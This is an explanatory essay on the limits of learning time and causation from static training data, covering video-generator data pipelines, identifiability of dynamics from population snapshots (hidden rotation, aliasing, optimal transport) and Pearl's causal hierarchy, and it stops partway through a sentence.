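# What AI models fail to learn about time and causation from static training data

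## Kinds of training data and the information about time they lose

AI models that produce video, steer robots or answer questions about events learn from stored photographs, film clips, text and sensor recordings. Most of this data preserves how things look better than their timing. A photograph has no duration, a clip from the web may run faster or slower than life, and a page of text rarely says how long every event it mentions lasted. A model trained on this data can reproduce the world's appearance in fine detail and still be wrong about how fast something happens, what happens out of view, or what would happen if someone intervened.

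A very large set of sharp photographs of a steadily swinging pendulum, taken from one spot at random moments, shows the arc that the bob travels even if the photographs are undated and unordered. It also shows where the bob moves slowly, because the bob appears there in more photographs. For small swings of amplitude A, the angle θ in the photographs has density 1/(π√(A² − θ²)), which is lowest at the bottom of the arc and rises steeply towards the ends. About 29% of the photographs show the bob in the two end strips, each covering 5% of the arc, and about 6% show it in the middle 10%.

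That formula does not include the period. A toy pendulum with a period of one second and a giant one with a period of ten seconds produce the same pile of pictures if each fills the frame, and a million more pictures of either would not tell them apart. A single picture also doesn't show whether the bob is moving left or right, because the bob passes every point of the arc equally often in both directions. The pictures don't show the effect of a push either. If a few of them show a hand touching the bob, the hand may have just thrown it outwards or just caught it.

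Outside knowledge can fill some of these gaps. If a ruler in the picture shows that the rod is one metre long, a physicist can calculate a period of about two seconds, but the law of gravity used in the calculation did not come from the pile. Real photographs also contain a little information about motion. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, treat motion blur as a strong cue to speed. If the exposure time is known, the length of the blur gives the speed but not the direction.

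### Basic terms

The pile of photographs is a training distribution, which is the range of examples a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. Each picture is a snapshot, an observation of a system at one moment with no link to the same system at another moment. A film of the pendulum would be a trajectory, a sequence of observations of one system in time order. The density above is a marginal, the distribution of a system's states at one moment without the links between moments. Here it covers only the part of the state that a camera can see.

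A system's state is everything about it at one moment, seen or unseen, that affects what happens next. The pendulum's state is its angle and velocity, but a sharp photograph shows only the angle. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that no single observation reveals velocity, acceleration or the continued existence of a hidden object. A system's dynamics are the rule by which its present state leads to later states. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses this rule as w(t+1) ~ T(· | w(t), a(t)), which means that the next state of the world depends, with some randomness, on the present state w(t) and any action a(t). A camera turns each state into a frame, and the learner has to infer T from the frames.

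An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. Giving the bob a push of known strength is an example. A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Photographs like those in the pile can identify the marginal but not the period.

A world model predicts how an environment will change. If it takes an action as input and predicts what follows, it is action-conditioned. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that researchers have applied it to predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators.

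### Four kinds of data, five kinds of loss

Data can lose five kinds of information about time. Order is which event came first. Rate is how much real time an event takes. Rhythm is the pattern of timing within an event, such as a pause before a jump or the even beat of a wheel. Hidden progress is change that continues while nobody is looking, such as water heating in a pot behind a closed door. Cause is what made an event happen, which determines what an intervention would change.

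| Data | Order | Rate | Rhythm | Hidden progress | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered images | Lost | Lost, apart from traces such as blur | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Short clips without a trustworthy clock | Kept within a clip, lost between clips | Lost | Relative timing kept within a clip, if playback is even | Lost outside the frame and beyond the clip's ends | Largely lost |
| Undated text | Partly kept, in words such as "then" | Kept where the writer gives a duration | Mostly lost | Kept where the writer mentions it | Often stated, seldom tested |
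| Recordings without actions | Kept | Kept, if the clock is sound | Kept | Lost outside the view | Largely lost |

The entry for images under "rhythm" needs a qualification. More of the photographs show the bob near the ends of its arc, which suggests that it slows down there, but only to someone who already assumes that it swings smoothly back and forth. A bob that jumped at random from place to place could produce the same set of photographs.

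Text differs from other kinds of training data because people often write about causes. Zhu observes that the text used to train large language models contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences, which could teach a model something about dynamics even though its training task is only to predict the next word. How much information about time the text preserves depends on the writer. A recipe may include a duration, as in "soak the beans overnight," or omit it, as in "fry until golden." If two undated pages name different mayors of the same town, a reader can't tell from the pages alone which one is out of date.

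Video from a traffic camera with an accurate clock preserves order, rate and rhythm, but it doesn't record what each driver did with the wheel or show what would have happened had the driver braked. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of world models for robots and vehicles, says that training on video alone teaches a model to extrapolate likely motion without exposing it to "controllable interventions", although the same opening frame can lead to different futures under different commands. Much of the video on the web lacks this information about actions and also has unreliable timing, so the rows of the table overlap in practice.

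Wu and colleagues describe video as a partial and lossy but ordered observation of the world. Unlike a set of snapshots, video provides evidence about the dynamics through the order and duration of its frames. "Static" is therefore a matter of degree, as the pendulum shows. Two pictures taken in quick succession, in a known order, show which way the bob is moving. A film of a whole swing gives the period in frames, and an accurate frame rate converts it to seconds. Learning how the bob responds to a push requires someone to push it and record how hard.

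### Training a video generator

A video generator is a model that produces video from text, an image or earlier frames. Developers disclose only part of how they build these models. *VidaForge* (2026), which presents an open version of the data pipeline, found that technical reports on many leading video models include little or nothing about data processing. The reports with more detail describe the same main steps.

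Developers first gather footage in bulk and cut it into short clips. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA started with 35 million hours of raw video for an earlier generator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, and cut it into more than 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds. For *Summer-22B*, Ryu and Han (2026) cut videos of 10 to 20 minutes into clips of 3 to 30 seconds, arguing that several unrelated scenes in one example would make learning harder. Cutting removes a clip's connection to what came before and after. A loaf that bakes for forty minutes can enter the training set as a few seconds of pale dough and, elsewhere, a few seconds of brown crust, with nothing to link the two. It can also enter as a time-lapse, which Ryu and Han explicitly accept because the scene changes gradually.

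Filtering then removes most clips. NVIDIA kept about 4% after filtering for blur, distortion, overlaid text and unsuitable motion. *Wan* (2025), the report on an open generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes sampling nearly static clips, such as interviews, less often; *Cosmos 3* treats a static video as grounds for rejection. Soaking, drying and cooling also involve little visible change, so these filters probably make slow processes rarer in the training data than they are in life. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA also sped up robot videos in which the movement was very slow, to make the pace of action consistent. Unless the speed-up factor is kept with each clip, a model cannot learn how long that robot takes to close its gripper, however much of this footage it is trained on.

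The captions for the surviving clips are usually written by a vision-language model, which takes text and images or video as input and produces text. It receives only a small sample of the frames, two per second in *VidaForge* and three per second in *Wan*. A pendulum six centimetres long swings back and forth in about half a second, so at two frames per second it would seem to hang still, and the caption could well describe it as motionless.

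The clips are then converted to a common frame rate. *Wan* uses five-second clips at 16 frames per second. *Beyond Prompt Imitation* (2026) describes how software converts cinema-style footage from 24 frames per second to 16 by picking the nearest frame, so that the result alternately advances by one source frame and by two. Frames recorded about 42 or 83 milliseconds apart are then all played 62.5 milliseconds apart, and a ball rolling at constant speed appears to lurch. The study's motion measures do not detect this unevenness because they compare every second output frame, and those are always three source frames apart.

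Video can also lose the rate of motion, which is a simpler problem than damage to rhythm. The frame rate written in a file (the nominal frame rate) sets how fast a player shows the frames. It may differ from the physical frame rate, at which the motion would run at real-world speed. For example, a scene filmed at 240 frames per second and saved at 24 plays at a tenth of its real speed. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) notes that many videos have an unspecified or changing playback speed.

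Another network, an autoencoder, compresses each clip. *Wan* shrinks video by a factor of four in time and eight in height and width. This turns 81 frames into 21 time steps, each covering a quarter of a second except the first. The decoder has to restore the timing within each quarter-second when it turns the steps back into frames.

Only now does the generator itself start to learn, and its task is to remove noise. Call the compressed clip z and a block of random noise of the same size ε. The training program picks a noise level k between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

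z(k) = (1 − k)·z + k·ε

The network receives the mixture, the value of k and the caption, and predicts ε − z, the direction from the clip to the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, averaged over clips, noise and noise levels. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise at k = 1, follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps to k = 0, and decodes the result. Here k measures the noise level, not time in the scene, and the error has no term for seconds or forces. A low error means that the network has learned which clips go with which captions, at whatever speeds those clips ran.

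Wang and colleagues see two further problems for learning causation at this stage. First, many video generators use every frame, including later ones, to produce each frame, which they think prevents the model from reasoning causally along the sequence. This concern seems overstated in principle, since a model with the correct joint distribution of all frames also has the correct distribution of later frames given earlier ones. Their second concern is harder to dismiss. If the prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple falls, we can't tell from the video whether the model captured anything about falling or merely followed the text.

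Developers have restored some of the lost information with labels. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) put the sampling frame rate of each training clip into its text prompt, as in "FPS-16". *Cosmos 3* also adds the duration and spaces the frames inside the model by time instead of by count, so that a step in a 30-frame-per-second clip is 0.8 times as long as one at 24. Both methods take the rate from the file, so a slow-motion clip saved at 24 frames per second is still treated as ordinary footage. To address causation, NVIDIA follows the first phase of *Cosmos 3*'s training by adding 61,300 hours of video paired with the movements of hands, robots, vehicles and cameras.

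### Video generators and world models

Researchers disagree on whether a generator trained in this way is a world model. OpenAI described video generators as world simulators when it introduced its own, Sora, in February 2024. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a video generator as an implicit world model joined to a renderer, which turns internal states into pictures. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers producing a plausible video a different task from predicting what follows from an action. He favours models that predict abstract features of a scene instead of its pixels. Wu and colleagues also distinguish generators that aim at plausible content from world models that learn how a state evolves.

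Part of this disagreement is about the definition of "world model", which Yue and colleagues concede is ambiguous. On the broad definition given above, a video generator that continues a scene counts as a world model, if perhaps a bad one. There is also a factual disagreement. Yue and colleagues suppose that training on large amounts of footage, from many viewpoints and times, brings a model close to the full state of the scene. Wu and colleagues stress that different states of the world can produce indistinguishable footage. Which of them is right depends on the footage. A second camera can reveal an object that the first one missed, but a million more clips of the pendulum without a clock would not help determine its period.

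## What snapshots can and cannot reveal about how a system moves

Dating the photographs would not necessarily reveal the pendulum's period. Suppose each photograph carries an exact time but shows a different pendulum, picked at random from a large set that swing at the same rate but out of step. At any moment the same share of the pendulums is near the ends of the arc, so the photographs from noon look like those from a second later, and the period can't be determined from them. If all the pendulums instead start from the left at noon, dated photographs taken often enough show them swinging to the right and back, which reveals the period. Whether snapshots determine the dynamics therefore depends on the kind of system, how it started and when the observer looked, and mathematicians have worked out many of the cases.

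### The problem in single-cell biology

Much of this mathematics was developed for biologists. In *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018) studied what can be learned from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules in a cell and so shows which genes are active. The measurement destroys the cell, so a biologist can measure thousands of cells on Monday and thousands of others on Tuesday, but never the same cell twice. In *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots*, Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2024) trace this kind of inference back to Aristotle, who dissected bird eggs at several stages of development. They also point to groundwater sensors, which record the spread of a contaminant but can't follow individual particles.

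Weinreb and colleagues start from a balance law. Let c(x, t) be the density of cells in state x at time t, v(x) their average velocity there, and R(x) the net rate at which cells appear there through division or arrival, less death and departure. Then

∂c/∂t = −∇·(cv) + Rc

Measuring more cells in the same way can't determine how they move, because even a perfect measurement of c is compatible with different movements. The direction of flow depends on where cells enter and leave the tissue, which the snapshot doesn't show. The velocity v is only an average, so a slow net drift may come from cells moving steadily one way or from large opposing movements that nearly cancel. Cells may also circulate without changing the density anywhere. And cells with the same RNA may differ in something unmeasured, such as the packing of their DNA, that leads them to different fates.

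### Flows that leave every snapshot unchanged

The third reason, circulation, has the most developed theory. It usually leaves out the entry and exit of cells and describes each member of the population by a stochastic differential equation,

dX = F(X) dt + σ dW

Here X is the state, F is the drift (the velocity that the dynamics prescribe in that state), and σ dW is a random kick. Over a short time dt, the state moves by F dt plus a random step whose standard deviation in each direction is σ√dt. The marginal ρ(x, t), the density of a large population at time t, then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

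∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρF) + (σ²/2)∇²ρ

The product ρF is a flux, which gives how much of the population the drift carries past a point per unit of time and in what direction. Its divergence, ∇·(ρF), is the outflow from a tiny region minus the inflow. The first term therefore lowers the density wherever the drift carries more of the population out than in. The second term describes how noise spreads the population from crowded places to sparse ones.

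Now add to F another flow h that satisfies ∇·(ρh) = 0. Since

∇·(ρ(F + h)) = ∇·(ρF) + ∇·(ρh) = ∇·(ρF)

the equation for ρ stays the same. The flow h moves individuals, but it carries as many into each region as out of it. Berman, Blickhan and Peherstorfer (2026), in *Leveraging Gauge Freedom for Learning Non-Gradient Population Dynamics of Stochastic Systems*, call this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change in the description that has no effect on the observations. If the condition on h holds at every moment, the systems with and without h have the same marginals for ever. No number of snapshots, however precisely dated, can distinguish them.

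The simplest example is a cloud of points in a plane whose density ρ depends only on the distance from the centre. The velocity field h(x, y) = ω(−y, x) rotates the whole cloud at ω radians per second. By the product rule, ∇·(ρh) = ρ∇·h + h·∇ρ. The first term is zero because rotation neither compresses nor expands the cloud. The second is zero because ∇ρ points along the radius and h is perpendicular to it. The rotation therefore leaves the density unchanged, so the cloud looks the same whether it is still or rotating.

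Snapshots can fail to reveal rotation even when the motion is noisy. Guan and colleagues repeat a standard example in which all particles start at the origin. In one system, the particles move only by random noise, with drift F = 0 and noise strength σ = 1. The other system has the same noise plus the rotation F(x, y) = (y, −x). At time t, both populations form a round Gaussian cloud with variance t in each direction, although the particles in the second system circle the origin as they spread.

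The pendulums that swing out of step also form a round cloud if we plot each one's angle against its velocity, scaled so that the orbit is a circle. They move around the circle at constant speed and are spread evenly along it. Photographs record only the angle, and because the circle stays evenly filled, the angles always have the density described earlier, however fast the pendulums swing. A steady rhythm can therefore be invisible in the marginals of a population. For the same reason, Weinreb and colleagues conclude that static snapshots cannot distinguish regular oscillations of cells from fluctuations with no consistent direction or period.

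Snapshots can fail to reveal how fast a process runs, even when nothing rotates. In *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics*, Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2026) compare dX = −X dt + dW with dX = −10X dt + √10 dW. In both systems the drift pulls points towards zero while the noise spreads them out, but everything in the second happens ten times as fast. If the population starts with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1/2, it keeps that distribution in both systems. More generally, multiplying the drift by α and the noise σ by √α leaves an equilibrium distribution unchanged.

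Fang, Gorin and Pachter (2025), in *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, found a similar trade-off when they estimated how far each cell had progressed through a process. Multiplying the rates at which cells process and break down RNA by any positive number, and dividing the assumed sampling times by the same number, leaves the predicted data unchanged. Their program therefore fixes the distribution of those times in advance, by default as uniform between 0 and 1 in arbitrary units. The snapshots alone don't contain the length of the process in hours, but a biologist who knows that a cell cycle lasts 24 hours can convert the rates to hourly rates by dividing them by 24.

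### Rotation that repeats between snapshots

An elongated cloud does show that it is turning, because its long axis points in a new direction. But if the observer sees it only at intervals, the speed may still be ambiguous. Nguyen and Malysheva (2026), in *Beyond Gradient Flow*, work this out for a Gaussian cloud with the drift

F(x) = (−aI + ωJ)x

where I is the identity matrix, J turns a vector by 90°, ω is the speed of rotation, and a > 0 sets the strength of a pull towards the centre. The covariance matrix Σ, which records the width of the cloud in every direction, is then

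Σ(t) = e^(−2at) R(ωt) Σ₀ R(ωt)ᵀ + (σ²/2a)(1 − e^(−2at)) I

where Σ₀ is the covariance at the start and R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. The first term is the original ellipse, turned by ωt and shrinking. The second is the round contribution of the noise, which contains no information about ω.

Suppose we take a snapshot every Δ seconds, starting at t = 0. If we replace ω by ω + π/Δ, the ellipse has turned by an extra k half-turns at time kΔ. An ellipse coincides with itself after a half-turn, so both values of ω give the same snapshots.

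When snapshots are taken one second apart (Δ = 1 second), a cloud that turns forwards by a quarter turn per second appears with its long axis horizontal, then vertical, then horizontal again. A quarter turn backwards per second gives the same sequence, and so does three quarters of a turn forwards. Half a turn per second looks the same as no rotation. Even a million snapshots taken at whole seconds could not distinguish between speeds that give the same sequence.

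Nguyen and Malysheva checked the formula numerically for an ellipse with starting variances of 2 and 0.7, observed every half-second. For ω = 0.8 and its faster counterpart, the covariances at five snapshot times agreed to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Halfway between the first two snapshots, they differed by 1.5, which is large compared with the variances.

Engineers call this effect aliasing. Unlike the hidden rotation of a round cloud, it can be reduced with a few well-timed snapshots. In the one-second example, an extra snapshot at 1.25 seconds would show the long axis at 112.5° for a quarter turn forwards, 67.5° for a quarter turn backwards and 157.5° for three quarters forwards. Only speeds that differ by a multiple of two full turns per second would remain ambiguous. The extra snapshot has to come early because the factor e^(−2at) makes the cloud rounder over time.

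Aliasing also affects films of a single object, such as the six-centimetre pendulum that seems to hang still at two frames per second.

### Conditions that make the motion identifiable

Several theorems show that marginals do determine the dynamics under certain assumptions. Guan and colleagues proved two of them for linear systems,

dX = AX dt + G dW

where A and G are constant matrices, so that the noise may be stronger in some directions than in others. The theorems assume that the observer sees the whole state and knows the marginal exactly at every instant, not only at intervals. What they aim to recover is the drift matrix A and the noise covariance GGᵀ.

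According to the first theorem, two different systems can share all their marginals only if the starting distribution has a generalized rotational symmetry. In its basic form, this means that for some nonzero matrix B, applying e^(Bθ) to every point leaves the distribution unchanged for every θ. A round cloud has this symmetry, and so does an elongated Gaussian centred on the origin, since its points could circulate along its elliptical contours. A uniformly filled square does not, because only quarter turns leave it unchanged. The theorem uses a slightly looser definition that also admits distributions that are Gaussian in just some directions. It also requires the starting distribution to have a moment generating function, which excludes some heavy-tailed distributions.

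The second theorem shows that ambiguity is rare even when the starting distribution has the symmetry. The pairs of matrices A and G for which ambiguity remains form a set of measure zero, so entries drawn at random from a continuous range would produce such a pair with probability zero. Almost every linear system changes the shape of the cloud in enough different ways over time that no single circulation can preserve all the shapes.

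The exceptions matter in practice even though they have measure zero. Real systems aren't random draws, and many have had time to settle into a steady state, which is one of the exceptions. *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* (Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues, 2021) gives the formation of blood and of sperm as examples, in which cells keep maturing while the proportions of the cell types stay the same. A snapshot of such a tissue is compatible with more than one drift. Guan and colleagues concede that the assumption of continuous observation cannot generally be dropped, because of aliasing, though they expect that further conditions would allow a theorem for snapshots at intervals.

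Another approach is to rule out rotation from the start. In a gradient flow, the drift is F = −∇Ψ, which pushes the population downhill on a landscape Ψ while noise of equal strength in all directions jostles it. For these systems, *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics* shows that continuously observed marginals determine both the drift and the strength of the noise if and only if the marginals change over time, provided that the landscape is fixed and its slope does not change too abruptly or grow too fast. The two systems that differ tenfold in speed are indistinguishable only because the population was already at equilibrium.

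Earlier theory required the analyst to know the strength of the noise, and a wrong value distorts the landscape. If the true landscape is flat, overestimating the noise produces a false valley, and underestimating it produces a false hill. Guan and colleagues also replaced continuous observation with three snapshots, under narrower conditions. The three marginals identify the true system with probability one from any countable list of gradient flows with smooth landscapes and the same starting distribution, provided the marginals differ and the observer chose the times at random within successive intervals. Any set of systems that a computer can represent is countable. But the result assumes exact marginals and doesn't establish how many samples would be enough to estimate them.

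Assuming a gradient flow can cause errors if the real system oscillates, as Weinreb and colleagues found when they tested population balance analysis, their method that assumes no oscillations. On 500 simulated cells with a two-gene switch, its predictions of each cell's fate had a correlation above 0.98 with the truth. They then simulated a circuit whose genes oscillate until the cell escapes into one of two stable states. The method identified the cells that had already escaped, but it could not predict the fates of those still oscillating, and it underestimated how long they would continue. On 3,803 real blood progenitor cells from mice, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with laboratory results, after the researchers excluded one cell type whose fate was disputed. The assumption can evidently do little harm in practice, but an analyst cannot tell from a snapshot when it will cause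 errors.

Nguyen and Malysheva allow rotation and assume instead that one drift F, which doesn't change with time, accounts for all the marginals. This helps because a flow that is invisible for one shape of cloud is usually visible for another. If h is invisible when the density is ρ₁, then

∇·h + h·∇log ρ₁ = 0

When the density later changes to ρ₂, the left-hand side becomes h·(∇log ρ₂ − ∇log ρ₁), which is zero only where h is perpendicular to the change in the slope of the log-density. For example, rotation about the centre of a round cloud becomes visible as soon as the cloud stretches.

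In m dimensions, m snapshots of Gaussian clouds with a common centre and generically different shapes rule out every hidden flow that a polynomial can describe. With only two shapes in three dimensions, some of these flows remain possible, including one that follows the equations of a freely tumbling rigid body. It moves points along the curves where a sphere meets an ellipsoid, and both snapshots have constant density along those curves.

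The theorem requires the observer to know both the density and how fast it is changing at each of these moments. Separate snapshots give only the density, so the aliasing example is consistent with the theorem even though each of its candidate drifts is constant in time. If the cloud stays round in some of its dimensions, no number of snapshots will reveal rotation within those dimensions.

Assuming a constant drift has the advantage that data can refute the assumption. If no single drift F fits all the snapshots, either the drift changes with time or the recorded variables leave out part of the state.

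Recovering a rotation from samples was difficult even in favourable simulations. Nguyen and Malysheva built a rotation into a system with 12 recorded variables but only four dimensions that mattered, and took five snapshots of 40,000 points each. They measured error relative to the true rotation, so an answer of "no rotation" scores 1. Their estimators averaged about 0.75 over 12 runs, against 0.31 for a method given the exact form of the system. Taking the five snapshots in about a seventh of the time raised the error from 0.78 to about 30, because the cloud barely changed shape between them. Snapshots can therefore be too close together to show a change of shape, or far enough apart to cause aliasing. In a nonlinear system, the estimators recovered nothing from independent snapshots. They had appeared to succeed in an earlier version of the test only because it followed the same particles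 from one snapshot to the next.

None of these results covers a photographed pendulum. Its force sets its acceleration, not its velocity, and a sharp photograph shows only its position. *Simulation-Free Learning of Population Dynamics with Wasserstein Lagrangian Residuals* (2026) examines systems of this kind and gives examples in which a finite set of position snapshots leaves the starting velocity open, even though the forces and friction are known. This happens when the possible trajectories cross at the moments of observation. For small swings the pendulum's angle is

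θ(t) = θ₀ cos Ωt + (v₀/Ω) sin Ωt

where θ₀ and v₀ are the starting angle and velocity and Ω is 2π divided by the period. At every half-period the sine is zero, so photographs taken at those moments contain no trace of the initial push.

### Why optimal transport and flow matching return no rotation

When more than one motion fits the snapshots, a program that reconstructs the motion still has to choose one, and the most common methods choose one without rotation. Optimal transport pairs the points of an early snapshot with those of a later one to minimize the average squared distance between paired points. Flow matching trains a neural network to predict velocities that carry one distribution into another, often along straight lines between points paired this way.

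Suppose one snapshot shows a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the next shows a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. If the real system made a quarter turn, a point at (2, 0) went to (0, 2). Optimal transport halves every horizontal coordinate and doubles every vertical one, which sends the same point to (1, 0). Both explanations match the two snapshots exactly but differ in between. Halfway through, optimal transport predicts a round cloud with a variance of 2.25 in every direction, whereas the rotating ellipse would be tilted at 45°. A third snapshot at that moment would rule out the optimal transport path, but the method would then join the three snapshots with two new rotation-free segments and fit them all again.

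The reason lies in the quantity that these methods minimise. Under mild conditions, any velocity field that fits the marginals is the sum of a gradient ∇φ, which has no rotation, and a hidden flow h with ∇·(ρh) = 0. Its average squared speed is

∫|∇φ + h|²ρ dx = ∫|∇φ|²ρ dx + ∫|h|²ρ dx

The cross term 2∫(∇φ·h)ρ dx is missing because integration by parts turns it into −2∫φ∇·(ρh) dx, which is zero. Adding a hidden flow therefore always increases the energy and never improves the fit, so the lowest-energy solution has h = 0. As Nguyen and Malysheva put it, the procedure deletes the circulation rather than shrinking it.

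They also proved that a rotation-free explanation exists for any smoothly changing marginals that meet some regularity conditions, as long as the velocity field may vary with time. So a perfect fit is no evidence that the real system doesn't rotate. In their simulation with a planted rotation of size 0.5, optimal transport returned a rotation of about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding. Its relative error stays at 1 even with unlimited data. Flow matching with optimal pairs has the same error for Gaussian snapshots. A Schrödinger bridge, which finds the most likely random paths between snapshots relative to a reference process, keeps exactly the hidden rotation its user built into the reference.

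Other rules can be used to choose among motions that fit the snapshots. Berman and colleagues let the user penalise compression instead of energy, which suits fluids. In one of their examples, a ring of Gaussian clusters turns at constant speed. A rotation-free field can reproduce its marginals with slightly less energy, but is so irregular that a network approximates it badly. The plain rotation is smooth and easy to learn. *A Call to Lagrangian Action* (Guan, Atanackovic and Neklyudov, 2026) replaces gradient flow with mechanics that include inertia, because a gradient flow always loses free energy and so cannot be periodic. Its algorithm takes initial velocities as well as snapshots. Such rules may lead to better guesses about oceans or flocks of birds, but the user has to know which rule suits the system.

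The video generators described earlier are also trained with a form of flow matching, but the path runs from random noise to a finished clip, not from one moment of a scene to the next. Rotation in that path is unrelated to whether a wheel turns in the video.

### From snapshots to photographs and video clips

Photographs collected from the web fit the setting of these theorems, usually in its least favourable form. They tend to lack dates, so they give one pooled marginal instead of a series over time. They also show only part of the state and mix many different systems. As with the pendulum, the missing information about motion has to come from elsewhere, such as text, film or an assumption built into the model.

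Video clips differ from snapshots because each clip is a short trajectory. Nguyen and Malysheva exclude velocity measurements and any record of which point in one snapshot corresponds to which in the next, because both add information that marginals lack. A clip usually provides both if its frames are close enough together to avoid aliasing. Zhang and colleagues note that their method can recover some oscillations if it receives velocity estimates. The theorems on hidden rotation therefore do not rule out a video generator learning how wheels turn. The exception is a perfectly uniform disc, which looks the same at every angle, so video reveals no more about its rotation than photographs do.

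The theorems do apply to whatever the clips leave out. In the earlier example, a training set shows a loaf baking only in separate clips of a few seconds. If the dough rises measurably within five seconds, each clip gives the speed of rising at one stage, and a learner could in principle link many such clips into the whole course of baking. If the change is too small to detect through the video's noise and compression, each clip is effectively a photograph. A learner might still guess the order of the stages from their resemblance, as biologists do with cells, but more clips of the same length would not show how long baking takes. The camera also doesn't record the oven's temperature, which can make similar loaves turn out differently, just as unmeasured properties send similar cells to different fates. Clips often omit their true playback speed and the effects of interventions too.

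## Why watching without acting leaves causes undetermined

A continuous recording with accurate timestamps and every frame in order can still fail to show what causes what. Suppose a camera in a chemical plant films a valve and an alarm for years but does not record the pressure in the pipe, which is high half the time. Operators open the valve in 90% of high-pressure cases and 10% of low-pressure ones. A little later, the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the pressure is high and 0.2 if it is low, whether or not the valve is open.

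The valve is open in half of all cases, and the pressure is high in 90% of those. Therefore

P(alarm | open) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The same calculation gives P(alarm | closed) = 0.26, so the alarm follows an open valve almost three times as often as a closed one. But if an engineer opens the valve every time, without looking at the gauge, the pressure is still high in only half the cases:

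P(alarm | do(open)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Keeping the valve closed also gives 0.5. The valve has no effect on the alarm.

More film of the same kind would not reveal this. In another plant, operators might toss a coin to decide whether to open the valve, and the valve might control the alarm, which sounds with probability 0.74 when the valve is open and 0.26 when it is closed. Film from either plant would show an open valve with an alarm in 37% of cases, an open valve without one in 13%, a closed valve with an alarm in 13% and a closed valve without one in 37%. But in the plant with the coin, P(alarm | do(open)) is 0.74. A model could predict the film as well as possible and still have no basis for choosing between 0.5 and 0.74.

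The valve opens before the alarm sounds, which rules out only the explanation that the alarm makes operators open the valve. A hidden common cause, such as the pressure, could still affect the valve first and the alarm afterwards. Similarly, street footage may show people putting up umbrellas before the pavement is soaked, but not the dark clouds that explain both.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

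The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels. Observational questions are about how likely Y is when X happens to be x. Interventional questions are about how likely Y would be if someone set X to x. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the example of a driver braking hard. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is an interventional question, and whether it was what prevented the accident is a counterfactual one.

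*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) derives all three levels from a structural causal model. The model consists of unrecorded background variables, their probabilities, and a function for each recorded variable that computes it from background variables and other recorded ones. In the plant, the background variables are the pressure and the random influences on the operators and the alarm.

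To answer an observational question, we draw values for the background variables, run the functions and look at the cases where X = x. For an intervention, we first replace the function for X with the constant x, which in the plant removes the operators' response to the pressure and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a counterfactual, we keep only the background values consistent with what actually happened, then replace the function for X and run the model again.

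Counterfactual questions can remain unanswered even after every possible experiment. If the valve was open and the alarm sounded, we might ask whether the alarm would also have sounded with the valve closed. It certainly would have if the random influence on the alarm is the same for both positions of the valve. But the alarm might have one random influence that matters when the valve is open and an independent one that matters when it is closed. The pressure was high with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, so the chance that the alarm would have sounded anyway is then about 0.78. No experiment can distinguish these two mechanisms, because nobody can run the same moment twice. The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* states that randomised trials can answer questions about interventions, but that counterfactuals require a model of the mechanisms or knowledge of its properties.

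### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The plant example illustrates a general result. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. As in the theorems on snapshots, "almost" means that the exceptions have probability zero. They all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For example, if Y always copies X exactly, experiments settle the counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, so for every model there is another that produces the same observations but differs in the effect of some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also contains this result.

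The proof constructs this other model for any case where one recorded variable affects another in the true model. It replaces all the background variables with a single hidden variable that sets every recorded variable directly, with probabilities that match the data. The observations are the same, but no recorded variable affects any other. This works whatever order the events come in, and the theorem already assumes that the mechanisms run in some order in time, so recording when each event happens does not avoid the problem. The theorem also covers a film of any finite length, if we count each pixel at each moment as a separate variable.

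If no recorded variable affects another in the true model, the construction adds an effect that never shows up in the observations. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery each occur in half of all patients, independently of each other. These data are consistent with a treatment that does nothing, but they could also come from a population in which a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment and, for some hidden reason, never receive it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

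Observational data can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. In another of their examples, doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would survive if nobody did.

None of this makes causal inference from observations impossible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but it has to start from causal assumptions. Suppose the plant also records the pressure, and the engineers know that nothing else influences both the valve and the alarm. They can then calculate the effect of opening the valve without ever experimenting:

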